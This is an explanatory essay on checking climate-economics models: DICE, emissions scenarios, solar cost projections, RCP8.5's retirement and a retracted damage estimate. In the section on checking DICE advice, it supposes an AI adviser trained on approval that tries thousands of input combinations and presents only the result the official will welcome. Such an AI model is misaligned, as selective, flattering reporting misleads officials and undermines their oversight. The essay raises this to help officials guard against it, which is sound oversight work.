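Michael Grubb of University College London and his co-authors examine the cost of cutting emissions. In DICE, the cost of a given cut depends on the year but not on what anyone did earlier. It also falls over time even if nobody builds any solar panels, which makes waiting look attractive.

They give three reasons why the past matters. Power stations and buildings last for decades, so fast changes are expensive. Building a technology makes it cheaper. Industries, infrastructure and institutions grow up around whatever a country already uses. The evidence for the second reason is extensive. Carbon Brief's *Why the low carbon transition may be much cheaper than models predict* (2021), a guest article by Grubb's team, draws on 228 journal articles. For much of the past forty years, solar costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of installed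 capacity, a rate that cuts costs by about two-thirds over five doublings.

To put this into DICE, Grubb and colleagues made part of the cost depend on how fast emissions cuts grow:

cost = *a* × *μ*^*θ* + *b* × (yearly change in *μ*)^*θ*

The first term comes from DICE and has *θ* as its exponent. The second is a transition cost, which a society stops paying once it has made the change. If all the cost is transitional, the best initial spending rises from 0.055 percent to about 0.3 percent of world output, because early spending makes every later cut cheaper.

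Grubb and colleagues suggest that at least half of the real cost is transitional, but offer this as a contention for further research. Building more of a technology can make it cheaper, but technologies that get cheaper also sell more. The few studies that tried to separate these effects found that building had a strong effect on costs. Expected progress can also be a reason to delay some emissions cuts. Grubb and colleagues cite earlier work by Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai, who showed that the best early cuts are smaller if costs fall through research instead of use.

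DICE-2023 only partly addresses the criticism. It limits how fast policy can tighten by letting the share of emissions cut rise at most 12 percentage points every five years. But the cost of the technology that replaces the last fossil fuels falls by 1 percent a year until 2050, regardless of how much of it anyone builds. In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus list technological change that responds to policy among the most important things the model leaves out.

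### Why keep using a model like this?

Barrage and Nordhaus argue that a model can be useful without being an exact replica, and that extra detail can get in the way. A small model can clearly show the trade-off between consumption now and later. It also keeps its parts consistent, so that the emissions from economic growth drive the warming that slows that growth.

Pindyck names the energy modeller John Weyant among those who might find his verdict too harsh, and he lists further arguments for the models. One is that a flawed model may be better than none. Another is that experts who give an opinion without a model still have one in their heads, where nobody can examine it.

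The critics' own work is perhaps the best evidence for this defence. Stern, Grubb and Glanemann's team could show how much their objections changed the results because DICE is public and small enough to alter. *The mortality cost of carbon* likewise added temperature-related deaths to the 2016 version and kept everything else the same, which isolated the effect of that omission in a way that is impossible with an expert's hunch.

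Pindyck replies that a flawed model beats no model only when its users are honest about the flaws, and that often they aren't. He would ask a range of experts how likely various catastrophes are and what emissions cuts would prevent them. In his example, world output in fifty years has a 20 percent chance of being 10 percent lower, a 10 percent chance of being 30 percent lower and a 5 percent chance of being 50 percent lower, so the expected loss is 7.5 percent. He would then divide the present value of avoiding such losses by the tonnes of emissions cuts needed to avoid them, which gives a rough social cost of carbon.

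This method has the advantage of making the guesses easy to see. But it still needs a discount rate, as Pindyck acknowledges, and the experts must work out how large the emissions cuts have to be. Even well-educated people answer that kind of question badly without a model, because it involves a stock with delays and feedback. The physical half of DICE can be used to calculate the cuts, and people can check its record.

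Pindyck does not treat his scepticism as a reason to do nothing. He compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, and he mentions the argument for starting with a carbon tax at the US government's estimate, then 21 or 33 dollars a tonne, and adjusting it later.

### Checking advice that comes from DICE

Suppose two AI advisers each run DICE-2023 without error, but one recommends a carbon price based on a social cost of carbon of $32 a tonne and the other recommends one based on $485. An official could verify every equation and rerun both calculations without finding a mistake, because the advisers differ only in the discount rate they use. Auditing the code cannot settle which rate is right, since the choice is partly a judgment about how much to care about people not yet born.

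The official could be misled even if neither adviser lies. The working paper reports that a good 2021 desktop computer ran eleven scenarios in 12 seconds, a rate of almost 80,000 a day. An AI system trained on officials' approval could try thousands of defensible combinations of inputs and present the one whose result the official is likely to welcome. Officials can guard against this by choosing the discount rate themselves before they see any results and by requiring the adviser to report every run.

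They should also ask how much worse the second-best policy is. In DICE-2023, the best path makes the world about 120 trillion dollars richer in present value than current policies do, and limiting warming to 2 °C makes it 107 trillion richer. The gap of roughly 12 trillion is about 0.2 percent of the total value of future consumption in the model, so a modest error in the damage function could reverse the order. An adviser who reported only that 2.6 °C is "optimal" would give the official far too much confidence in that number.

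It is more useful to ask the adviser what would have to be true for the recommendation to change. Barrage and Nordhaus answer this for the 2 °C limit, which passes the cost-benefit test if the discount rate is 2 percent, or if damages at 3 °C are around 9 percent of output instead of 3.1. An official can take a position on the discount rate and defend it in public, but has to rely for the damage estimate on economists who are extrapolating from data on a cooler world.

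## The record of emissions scenarios and energy cost projections

Nobody will know for decades how well DICE projected the year 2100, but people can already check some projections from other climate-policy models. Projections made in the early 2010s with process-based models, the detailed kind that the IPCC mostly uses, were badly wrong about how fast solar power would get cheaper between 2010 and 2020. The same models also produce emissions scenarios, which are much harder to score.

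### How a model produces a scenario

A scenario is a possible future that follows from stated assumptions, with no claim that it is likely. A modelling team starts with a storyline about population, economic growth, technology and politics and turns it into numbers. A computer model then typically searches for the cheapest mix of power stations, fuels, vehicles and land use that meets demand within the limits of the storyline, such as a carbon price. That mix determines the emissions, and a climate model calculates the warming they cause.

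The IPCC's 2014 assessment drew on 1,134 emissions scenarios. Full climate models take too much computing time to run on more than a few, so an international project chooses a small set for everyone to use. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set, which has seven scenarios and is meant for the next IPCC assessment. In the Medium scenario, governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025. In the High scenario, they roll those policies back and clean technology develops slowly.

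Several teams quantified the storylines, and the project chose one version of each. The seven chosen versions come from seven different models, so the gap between Medium and High partly reflects differences between two models. The scenarios also leave out the harm from warming, partly so that researchers who estimate this harm later don't count it twice. In High, warming passes 3 °C in the 2080s without affecting the projected economy.

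Scenarios are hard to score because they are conditional. In the Medium scenario, the world emits 34 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100 if governments keep their 2025 policies. If governments change those policies in 2027, nobody will observe what emissions would have been under the old ones. Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, because the available methods require judgements that many researchers don't share. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and they call this a subjective judgement. They add that the real future may lie outside the whole range, so hardly any outcome could prove the set wrong.

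### The projected and actual cost of solar power

The cost assumptions in a scenario are easier to check against outcomes. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The table applies each rate to a system that cost 1,000 dollars in 2010.

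| | Yearly fall in cost | Cost in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | $768 |
| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | $539 |
| Actual | 15% | $197 |

Costs fell by about 80 percent in ten years, but an official who treated the range of projections as the range of possible outcomes would have felt sure that they could not even halve. Asking more teams would not have helped, since all nine made the same mistake.

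A much simpler method did better. Wright's law turns the pattern that Grubb's team described for solar power, a steady percentage fall in cost with each doubling, into a formula:

cost = *C* × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C* and *x*₀ are the cost and cumulative production at the start, and *x* is cumulative production later. If *b* is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 percent. Way and colleagues report that a forecast made with this rule in 2010 came far closer to the cost of solar power in 2020 than any of the models did.

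Many process-based models also use Wright's law, but their builders added limits. One is a floor cost, below which the technology's cost can never fall. Suppose solar power costs 1,000 dollars a kilowatt, each doubling of cumulative production cuts that by 20 percent, and the modeller sets a floor of 500 dollars. After six doublings, Wright's law alone gives 262 dollars, but the model gives 500. Another common limit is a cap on how fast solar power can grow. Both limits break the reinforcing loop between falling costs and growing sales.

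Modellers set these limits because many of the models assume perfect foresight and would otherwise project solar power being built faster than any real industry could build it. But nobody knew how strict the limits should be. Way and colleagues point out that every such limit makes clean technology look worse, and that real costs have repeatedly fallen below the assumed minimums.

Many scenarios gave solar power a small role, partly because they relied on old cost data. *Solar photovoltaics is ready to power a sustainable future* (Victoria, Haegel and colleagues, 2021) examined the reasons, and LUT University, where one of the co-authors works, summarises two main ones. Most of the models behind IPCC reports assumed that solar plants would cost more than 1,000 dollars a kilowatt in 2050, although large plants already cost substantially less in 2021. The models also underestimated how much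 of the energy system could run on renewable electricity, either directly or through fuels made with it. These causes reinforce each other, because models project less electrification when they assume that electricity is expensive.

Cost projections have since improved, but they are still too high. *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, compared 40 studies published from 2020 on, with more than 150 scenarios. Most now start from roughly the right present cost, then assume that progress will slow. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that a large solar plant would cost 1,500 dollars a kilowatt in 2050. In 2024 it lowered that projection to 700, but the world average had already fallen to about 500 by the end of 2023. Some of the studies rely on data from 2015, and only a handful explain how they forecast costs, so a reader often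 can't tell where the pessimism comes from.

Scenarios dominated by renewable energy can have this problem too. *Systematic Underestimation*, from the German solar institute ISFH, summarizes 60 scenarios in which at least 95 percent of electricity is renewable. About 18 percent of them assume that solar will still cost more than 500 euros a kilowatt in 2050. Meanwhile, according to the European Commission's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026), investment in solar power fell by 11.5 percent in 2025 while newly installed capacity rose by more than 15 percent, which suggests that investment per new kilowatt fell by about 23 percent.

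### Nuclear power, carbon capture and carbon removal

A guest article at Carbon Brief reports that the models erred in the other direction for some of solar power's competitors, overestimating how far their costs would fall and in some cases missing cost increases. Way and colleagues give nuclear power as an example of a technology that became more expensive. They also say that carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide and puts it underground, has not become any cheaper in fifty years of commercial use by oil companies. Yet the IPCC's 2014 assessment stressed the importance of bioenergy and carbon capture and did not single out solar power.

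Opposite errors can cancel out in a total. If a model overestimates the cost of a plan's solar power by 40 billion dollars and underestimates the cost of its carbon capture by the same amount, its estimate of the total cost will still be right. An official who checked only the total would miss both errors and build too little solar power and too much carbon capture.

The errors don't all go in the same direction. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues found that projections for offshore wind were close to actual costs, and that electricity from rooftop solar panels has cost more on average than even the highest projections.

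Carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, is the largest assumption that nobody can yet check against outcomes. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) adds up how much of it the new scenarios need by 2150. The scenario with the lowest peak in warming needs 655 billion tonnes. The one that overshoots 1.5 °C by more and then cools the planet again needs 2,360 billion, roughly sixty years of emissions at today's rate. It stores about 1,750 billion tonnes of that underground, more than the prudent limit of 1,460 billion given in one recent estimate. Many of the technologies involved are at an early stage, and the scenarios can't show whether their costs will fall as those of solar power did or stay flat as those of carbon capture have.

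### The retirement of the highest scenario

For about fifteen years, much climate research used a scenario called RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 stands for watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. In RCP8.5, published in 2011, coal use grows fivefold and carbon dioxide emissions triple by the end of the century.

In April 2026 Van Vuuren and colleagues declared emissions that high implausible, citing the falling cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and the recent path of emissions. Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model:

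| | SSP5-8.5 | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emitted in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 126 | 55 | 34 |
| Total for 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | 7,600 | 3,820 | 2,814 |
| Warming in 2100 | 4.7 °C | 3.3 °C | 2.9 °C |

Hausfather puts the gap between the old top scenario and the path of current policies at roughly 1.7 °C, but credits real progress with only about 0.7 °C of it. The remaining degree was never a likely outcome, so the gap does not prove that climate policy has already prevented more than a degree of warming. The 0.7 °C estimate comes from *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster. The paper averages the published scenarios without new climate policy, which gives about 3.5 °C, and compares that with 2.8 °C from a provisional version of the Medium scenario. The final version gives 2.9 °C, which would reduce the difference to 0.6 °C. The paper stresses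 that nobody can know what would have happened without the policies, so its average is only a more defensible starting point than RCP8.5.

The lower ceiling also doesn't rule out 4 °C of warming. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* explains that the climate may be more sensitive than the best estimate, or that land and oceans may absorb less carbon than expected. Warming also continues after 2100. In the High scenario, warming by around 2150 reaches the level that earlier projections gave for 2100.

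### Did RCP8.5 mislead people?

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who has criticised RCP8.5 for years, argues in *The Retreat Continues* (2026) that researchers need to reconsider tens of thousands of studies that relied on implausible scenarios. CEI's *RCP8.5*, a post by a US advocacy group that opposes much climate regulation, goes further and blames the scenario for numerous costly rules. President Trump's claim that the IPCC had admitted its projections were wrong is false, according to *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026). The announcement came from the scenario project, which researchers run under the World Climate Research Programme.

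Hausfather and colleagues reply that RCP8.5 was always a worst case. When its developers chose it, it was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, and global emissions had just risen by 30 percent in a decade. Many people then presented it as "business as usual". The three researchers blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it.

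The two sides disagree less about the facts than their argument suggests. Both say that RCP8.5 was not the likely future and that many people treated it as if it were. The reply is right that a worst case can be useful, since engineers also test bridges with loads they never expect. But "90th percentile" only ranks RCP8.5 among the scenarios that modellers happened to publish, so it doesn't mean that the world had a 10 percent chance of doing worse. Nobody had estimated that chance, so readers assumed one themselves.

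Correcting the misreading also took a long time. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the most likely outcome. The scenario was retired six years later.

How much research has to be redone depends on what each study estimated. A study of what 3 °C of warming would do to wheat can still be used, because its result applies whenever the world reaches 3 °C. A study that projected a city's damage by 2080 is more likely to need redoing, because its result depends on how much warming occurs by then. To show which regulations would now fail a cost-benefit test, analysts would have to repeat the original calculations with a lower emissions scenario.

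The critics also leave out the projections that overestimated the cost of solar power. These made climate policy look less affordable, whereas exaggerated emissions paths made it look more urgent. The two errors are related, because a modeller who expects solar power to stay expensive will find a century of growing coal use easier to believe. An official in 2014 who had corrected the emissions path but kept the solar cost projections would have had advice biased against acting.

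Medium could be misread in the same way. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn that it is not a "most likely" scenario, but it is the only one that follows current policies, and Pielke already proposes the range between it and the next lower scenario as a baseline. The estimated upper limit of plausible emissions also changed quickly. The provisional April version of High and the final version were both meant to be as high as plausible, but by Pielke's count, total fossil fuel emissions fell by a fifth between them, from 4,349 billion tonnes to 3,438 billion, in about three months. Some change was to be expected because the April figures were placeholders.

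Pielke reports in *The World's Most Important Science Advisory Committee* that 16 of the 29 people who created the new scenario data work at two European institutes, and that many of the researchers involved also built earlier generations of scenarios. This is a reason to worry about shared blind spots. But the project took comments from an advisory group of about 80 people and put its design through several rounds of review, and few people outside the field know how to build such scenarios.

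### Separating errors in emissions from errors in physics

Physical climate models have a better record, and the main reason anyone can tell is that their errors come apart. Such a model's projection of warming is roughly

warming = *r* × *F*

where *F* is the extra heating from greenhouse gases and other causes, and *r* is how much the planet warms for each unit of heating. Suppose a modeller in 1990 assumed 2 units of heating and 0.5 °C per unit, and so projected 1 °C. If emissions grew more slowly than expected and the heating was only 1.6 units, the planet would warm by 0.8 °C. The projection was 25 percent too high, but the physics was right and the whole error lay in the emissions.

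In 2020 Hausfather and three other researchers published a comparison of 17 global temperature projections, made between 1970 and 2007, with the warming that followed. Ten projections were consistent with that warming, and 14 were once the researchers allowed for the difference between assumed and actual heating. This is good evidence that climate models get global average temperature right, though it doesn't test their projections of regional rainfall.

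The new scenarios take the separation further. In earlier rounds, modellers set the amount of carbon dioxide in the air in their climate models. This time, most models will receive the emissions and calculate how much stays in the air. Van Vuuren and colleagues also ask each group to run at least one scenario the old way, so that errors in the modelled carbon cycle appear as a difference between the two runs.

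Even with good physics, the projected warming from a single emissions scenario spans a wide range. In Hausfather's calculations, the Medium scenario leads to between 2.2 and 3.9 °C of warming in 2100 (5th to 95th percentile). That 1.7 °C spread is as wide as the gap between the central estimates for the highest and lowest of the seven scenarios.

### Testing process-based models

Energy modellers can't separate their errors so neatly because, unlike physical laws, companies and governments change their behaviour after somebody publishes a projection, sometimes in response to it. Researchers have still developed six ways to evaluate process-based models.

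| Method | What researchers do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | Start the model in the past and compare its results with history | A good fit can come from errors that cancel out |
| Near-term observation | Compare old projections with what has happened since | A few unusual years can mislead |
| Stylised facts | Look for broad historical patterns, such as a shift to electricity as incomes rise | A mismatch is hard to trace to its cause |
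| Model hierarchy | See whether a much simpler model gives similar results | Modellers now seldom build the simple version |
| Model comparison | Give several models the same task | The models may share a mistake |
| Sensitivity analysis | Change the inputs and see how much the results move | The real world may react differently |

Early observations revealed the error in the solar projections, but they can also mislead. In the 2000s, while China was rapidly building coal plants, global emissions ran near the top of the scenarios published around 2000. Anyone who compared those scenarios with actual emissions after ten years would have concluded that the high ones were the realistic ones. Over the whole period from 1990 to 2020, however, emissions stayed close to the middle of the range.

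Modellers have answered their critics. Keppo, Butnar and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the possibility space*, take up six common complaints. Critics say that the models:

- treat people and firms as too much alike
- handle the spread of new technology badly
- leave out much of how capital markets work
- connect energy too loosely to the rest of the economy
- explore too narrow a set of policies
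- produce results that people misinterpret.

Keppo and colleagues reply that critics tend to treat very different models as one thing, and they point to work already under way. Their objection is fair for several of the complaints, since a gap in one model may not exist in another. It is weak for solar power, where nine teams with different models all projected far too slow a decline in costs.

Another defence is that energy models should not be scored on their forecasts. *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* (Huntington, 2021), which draws on decades of model comparisons at Stanford University, argues that policymakers should use the models to learn how a system works instead of to forecast it. An official can learn from a model that a carbon price cuts emissions more cheaply than a patchwork of rules, even if every number in the model is wrong. But the advice to build carbon capture before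 solar came directly from the models' cost estimates. When a recommendation depends on a cost, an overseer has good reason to check how accurate past estimates of that cost were.

### What an AI adviser would have to publish now

Suppose an AI adviser recommends an energy plan today, and an official wants to score its cost forecast in 2036. The adviser should publish a rule that links cost to how much people build. If it gave only a single cost for 2036, a miss could come from a bad understanding of costs or from a bad guess about how much people would build. The world had about 2.95 terawatts of solar power at the end of 2025. If a plant costs 500 dollars a kilowatt now and each doubling of capacity cuts that by 20 percent, a new one will cost 400 dollars a kilowatt when the world reaches 5.9 terawatts, 320 at 11.8 and 256 at 23.6. In 2036 the official can look up the actual capacity and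 check whether the actual cost matches the rule.

Way and colleagues tested Wright's law by fitting it to data from before a chosen year, feeding in what people actually built afterwards, and comparing the forecast costs with the real ones. For solar power, wind and batteries, most of the real costs fell within the forecast range. In earlier tests, with about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, errors up to 20 years ahead were about as large as the method predicted. The method also requires a forecast of how much people will build, which is itself hard to make. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, identifies biases in the usual way of making that forecast.

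The adviser should also give ranges, and the official should agree in advance how to score them. Counting how many outcomes fall inside isn't enough, since an adviser could always give a range from zero to infinity. For ranges that should contain the outcome 90 percent of the time, a standard score is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the outcome misses it

and lower is better. Suppose one adviser forecasts 280 to 360 dollars and another forecasts 100 to 700.

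| Actual cost | Score for 280–360 | Score for 100–700 |
|---|---|---|
| $320 | 80 | 600 |
| $270 | 280 | 600 |
| $230 | 1,080 | 600 |

The confident adviser wins if it is right or nearly right and loses badly if it is far off.

These forecasts should cover the options that the adviser rejected as well as the ones it recommended, so that people can find out whether it underrated nuclear power or overrated carbon capture. They should also cover many technologies, because the 2,905 projections showed that thousands of forecasts about solar power amount to little more than one test. The adviser should also say how likely it thinks each path is. Van Vuuren and colleagues have respectable reasons for not doing this, but an official who has to choose a plan needs some probability, and without one readers make up their own, as they did with RCP8.5.

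Whoever runs an AI adviser should keep a working copy of it, with its model and inputs. Otherwise, after the developer replaces it, nobody could rerun it with the actual fuel prices and policies to see which part of the advice failed.

Rather than wait to see whether an AI adviser's forecasts are accurate, an official might ask it to "forecast" 2020 from 2010 data. Way and colleagues could run such tests fairly because their formula used only the earlier data. A language model's training data probably includes the cost of solar power in 2020, so a good result might only show that the model is reproducing its training data.

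Even a careful score in 2036 would not show whether the adviser's plan for 2100 was a good one, which is the largest question. In Hausfather's calculations, the world passes 2 °C in the 2040s under the High scenario and around 2050 under Medium, so temperatures under the two scenarios will have barely separated after ten years. The official could learn by then how accurately the adviser had projected the cost of solar panels and batteries.

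## How an error in a climate damage estimate was found

In December 2025 the journal *Nature* retracted an estimate of what climate change will cost the world economy by 2050. Nobody could yet check the estimate against the outcome, but critics found its faults by rerunning the calculation and reported them to the journal in 2024. The journal did not publish their critiques until August 2025. By the time of the retraction, central banks had been using the estimate in their climate scenarios for a year.

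### From past weather to future income

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) projected that within 26 years world income would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, regardless of future emissions. The likely range was 11 to 29 percent. The three researchers worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany.

They started with about 40 years of economic growth in more than 1,600 regions and used regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best fit past data, to link it to the weather. In simplified form:

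growth this year = *b*₀ × warming this year + *b*₁ × warming last year + … + *b*₁₀ × warming ten years ago + everything else

"Warming" here means the change in average temperature from one year to the next. The full model also included rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature. After the researchers estimated the weights by regression, they applied them to the weather that climate models project.

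The estimated damage depends heavily on the weights given to earlier years. Suppose 1 °C of warming cuts growth by one percentage point in the year it arrives. If the effect stops there, income ends up 1 percent lower. If the effect halves every year, the total loss is about 2 percent, and if it stays at full strength for ten more years, about 10 percent. Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, objected that the estimated temperature effects did not fade. Pielke summarises the objection in *Too Big to Fail* by saying that, under the estimates, a change in temperature would hurt growth as much seven years later as in the first year.

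### Adoption by central banks

In early November 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the estimate into its long-term scenarios. Banks and their supervisors use these scenarios to test how climate change could affect the financial system. The network's previous damage function included only changes in average temperature. NGFS (2024) explained that the new one covered more kinds of weather and included lasting effects, which made the projected losses much larger. Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies climate risk for investors, reported in *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* that the losses roughly tripled, to 15 percent of output by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100. It thought even these figures were too low.

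*Nature* had already received two critiques of the paper by then. According to Pielke's chronology, the first arrived on 8 May 2024, three weeks after publication, and the second on 16 September. Neither was public, but on 6 November, the same week the scenarios came out, the journal added a warning about the paper's reliability.

### Removing one country at a time

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University wrote the September critique. They found the error with a leave-one-out check, as the Daily Herald reported: they removed one country from the data, recalculated the projection, put the country back and removed the next. Almost every country made only a slight difference. Uzbekistan changed the result dramatically, as the figures in The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* show:

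| Projected loss of world output | All countries | Without Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| By 2100 | 62% | 23% |

The figures for 2100 assume RCP8.5, the emissions scenario that researchers have since retired as implausible.

A made-up example shows how one country can do this. Suppose researchers have data on one hot year in each of 100 countries. In 99 of them, growth was half a percentage point lower than usual. In the last, a data error makes output appear to fall by 90 percent. The average effect is then

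(99 × 0.5 + 90) / 100 = 1.4 percentage points

which is almost three times the true figure. Removing any of the 99 sound countries leaves the average at 1.4, but removing the faulty one brings it down to 0.5. A long projection then enlarges the mistake. If the economy lost 0.5 percent of its output to heat every year, it would be 12 percent smaller after 26 years and 32 percent smaller after 76. At 1.4 percent a year, those losses become 31 and 66 percent.

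The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the Uzbek error to a currency conversion. The figures for 1995 to 1999 came from United Nations reports, and somebody had converted them at market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect what money buys in each country. The figures from 2000 on came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, and output seemed to fall by about 90 percent where the two sources met. Because the regression included the weather of the current year and ten earlier years, that fall could be attributed to the weather in many ways.

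A leave-one-out check shows which countries strongly influence the result, but somebody still has to find out whether the cause is a real event or an error in the data. Schötz, Hassel and Otto (2025), in *Rethinking Climate Econometrics*, give an example of each. Iraq's output per person fell by 65 percent in 1991 because of the Gulf War. An earlier version of the regional dataset that Kotz and colleagues used showed Madrid's output per person falling by almost 90 percent in 1995, perhaps because of a misplaced decimal point. A later version shows a rise of 5 percent. Schötz and colleagues warn against starting with the regression and deleting whatever doesn't fit, because researchers could then choose their answer. They look up the cause of each extreme value and remove the value only if they find an explanation unrelated to climate.

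### Twenty regions that rise and fall together

The critique that *Nature* received in May concerns how much the data can prove. Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at the Potsdam Institute itself, wrote it. Kotz and colleagues had divided each country into about 20 regions on average, which gave them far more data points than earlier studies of whole countries. But regions of the same country share a government and a currency, and often go into recession together.

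Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, measured how closely the regions' growth moved together once the model had accounted for the weather. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical movement. The average correlation was 0.65 between regions of the same country and close to zero between different years in the same region. The original analysis had allowed for correlation between years but not between regions.

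A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If *m* measurements all correlate with one another at *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as that of

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent measurements. For 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 1.5. The formula describes a simple average, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect on a regression. Schötz therefore reran the regression itself, using the original data and code, and let regions of the same country move together. Average temperature, which drives most of the projected losses, no longer had a statistically significant effect. In the original paper, the losses under high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049. In the rerun, they did not do so before 2100.

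This means that researchers cannot use these data to distinguish a large loss from a small one. It doesn't show that warming is harmless. No leave-one-out check would have revealed the problem, since it affects every country with more than one region.

### The revision and the retraction

On 6 August 2025, *Nature* published the Stanford critique, and Kotz and colleagues posted a revised analysis. *Nature* published Schötz's critique a week later. In the revision, Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek figures, dropped growth rates that spanned two data sources, added a more flexible control for economic trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The projected loss by mid-century fell from 19 to 17 percent, and its likely range widened from 11–29 to 6–31 percent.

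The revised estimate was 17 percent, although removing Uzbekistan from the original analysis had given 6. The Potsdam Institute reports only the combined effect of the data correction and the new controls, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Hsiang objected that the researchers had changed the method to keep their answer, and Hopper suspected cherry-picking. The institute replies that every change answered a point the critics had raised, and that removing Uzbekistan now leaves the estimate within the main range. Making the changes one at a time would show who is right, and anyone can do this using the published *Data and code for "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025).

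The new range is probably still too narrow. The authors allowed for correlation only between regions within 500 kilometres of each other, because they found very little beyond that distance. But Schötz's figures show that distance is the wrong criterion. For regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart, the average correlation is −0.02 if they are in different countries and 0.66 if they are in the same one. Only about 2 percent of all pairs of regions share a country, so an average over all distant pairs hides the high correlation within countries. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not resolved the issues he raised.

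The journal retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. The authors agreed that the changes were too substantial for a correction. They and the Potsdam Institute took full responsibility in the institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) and announced that they would submit a new version for review. No revised version seems to have appeared in a journal by early December 2026.

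In August 2025 the central banks' network, NGFS, told users that the authors had revised their analysis "with limited impacts on results". That was true of the authors' own revision, which nobody had reviewed, but a bank that read only this notice would not have learned that removing one country cut the losses by about two-thirds. After the retraction, NGFS (2025) kept the scenarios available with a warning. It noted that results that don't use the damage estimate still stand, including most of those on the economic effects of climate policy. It also promised a new method for the next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and a new independent scientific committee to advise on them. As of 23 October 2026, the NGFS list of publications did not include those scenarios.

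### Whether the correction came in time

The Potsdam Institute calls the episode an example of science "functioning healthily". EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* agrees, and adds that its own estimates, made from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude as the retracted ones. Much supports this reading. The authors shared their data and code, accepted the main criticisms and agreed to the retraction. Hsiang was unlikely to be trying to play down climate damage, since he had co-written a well-known 2015 paper that projected large losses. But an official who knows only the order of magnitude can't tell whether to plan for a loss of 6 percent or 19.

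Pielke thinks the correction came far too late. He notes that the US Congressional Budget Office, the World Bank and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility had also used the paper. Before publication, one of *Nature*'s reviewers had found the results hard to believe. Pielke suspects that the journal held the critiques back until the authors had a revision ready. The dates are consistent with this, but also with the ordinary practice of letting authors respond to a critique before it appears.

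According to his chronology, the Stanford team submitted its critique five months after the paper came out, and the critique took almost eleven more months to reach the public. Schötz's took fifteen. Hopper estimates that anyone could have confirmed the Uzbek problem in about a day. The research record was corrected in under twenty months, but the central banks adopted the estimate while both critiques were still unpublished at the journal. The banks could have protected themselves by running a leave-one-out check before adoption, or by asking the journal in November 2024 what its warning was about.

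### Checking thousands of AI-written analyses

Suppose a finance ministry receives 1,000 AI-written analyses like this one every year. The ministry can require data and code with each, and a computer can do the leave-one-out checks. With 80 countries in each analysis, that makes 80,000 reruns. If each rerun took a day, as Hopper estimates for this paper, 1,000 computers would need 80 days, though many analyses would run much faster.

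The ministry should decide in advance what counts as a warning. *Age-group visibility in WHO schistosomiasis reporting*, a study of treatment for a parasitic disease, flagged any country whose removal changed the result by at least 2 percentage points or 10 percent. In the climate damage estimate, Uzbekistan would have exceeded both limits. But if only 1 percent of the 80,000 reruns raised a flag, someone would have to investigate 800 cases, each of which might reflect a real event, such as the Gulf War, or an error, such as a bad currency conversion. Automatic searches for odd data points have the same limitation. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures* (2018), Pretis and colleagues used one that flagged 81 observations, when about seven would be expected by chance. They could only suggest measurement errors or the collapse of the Soviet Union as possible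 reasons.

Some other checks need even less judgement. For example, a program could convert the units in every analysis and compare the answers. In *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, Pielke (2026) reran a 2025 study in which Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin attributed 28 trillion dollars of losses to fossil fuel companies. By his calculation, the same method gives 43 trillion if the temperatures are in Fahrenheit and 359 trillion if they are in Kelvin, although the choice of scale should make no difference. He also found that a third of the total came from 14 data points from Honduras, where the data source changed in 2001. These are one critic's findings, and he has invited the two researchers to respond. He published his code so that others can test the findings.

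People's time would be best spent checking the datasets. If hundreds of AI-written analyses used the same faulty Uzbek figures, somebody could correct them once at the source, and the ministry could rerun every analysis. Schötz and colleagues noticed that World Bank data showed Oman's output per person growing a millionfold in 1965. They reported the error, and it was corrected in a later version of the data.

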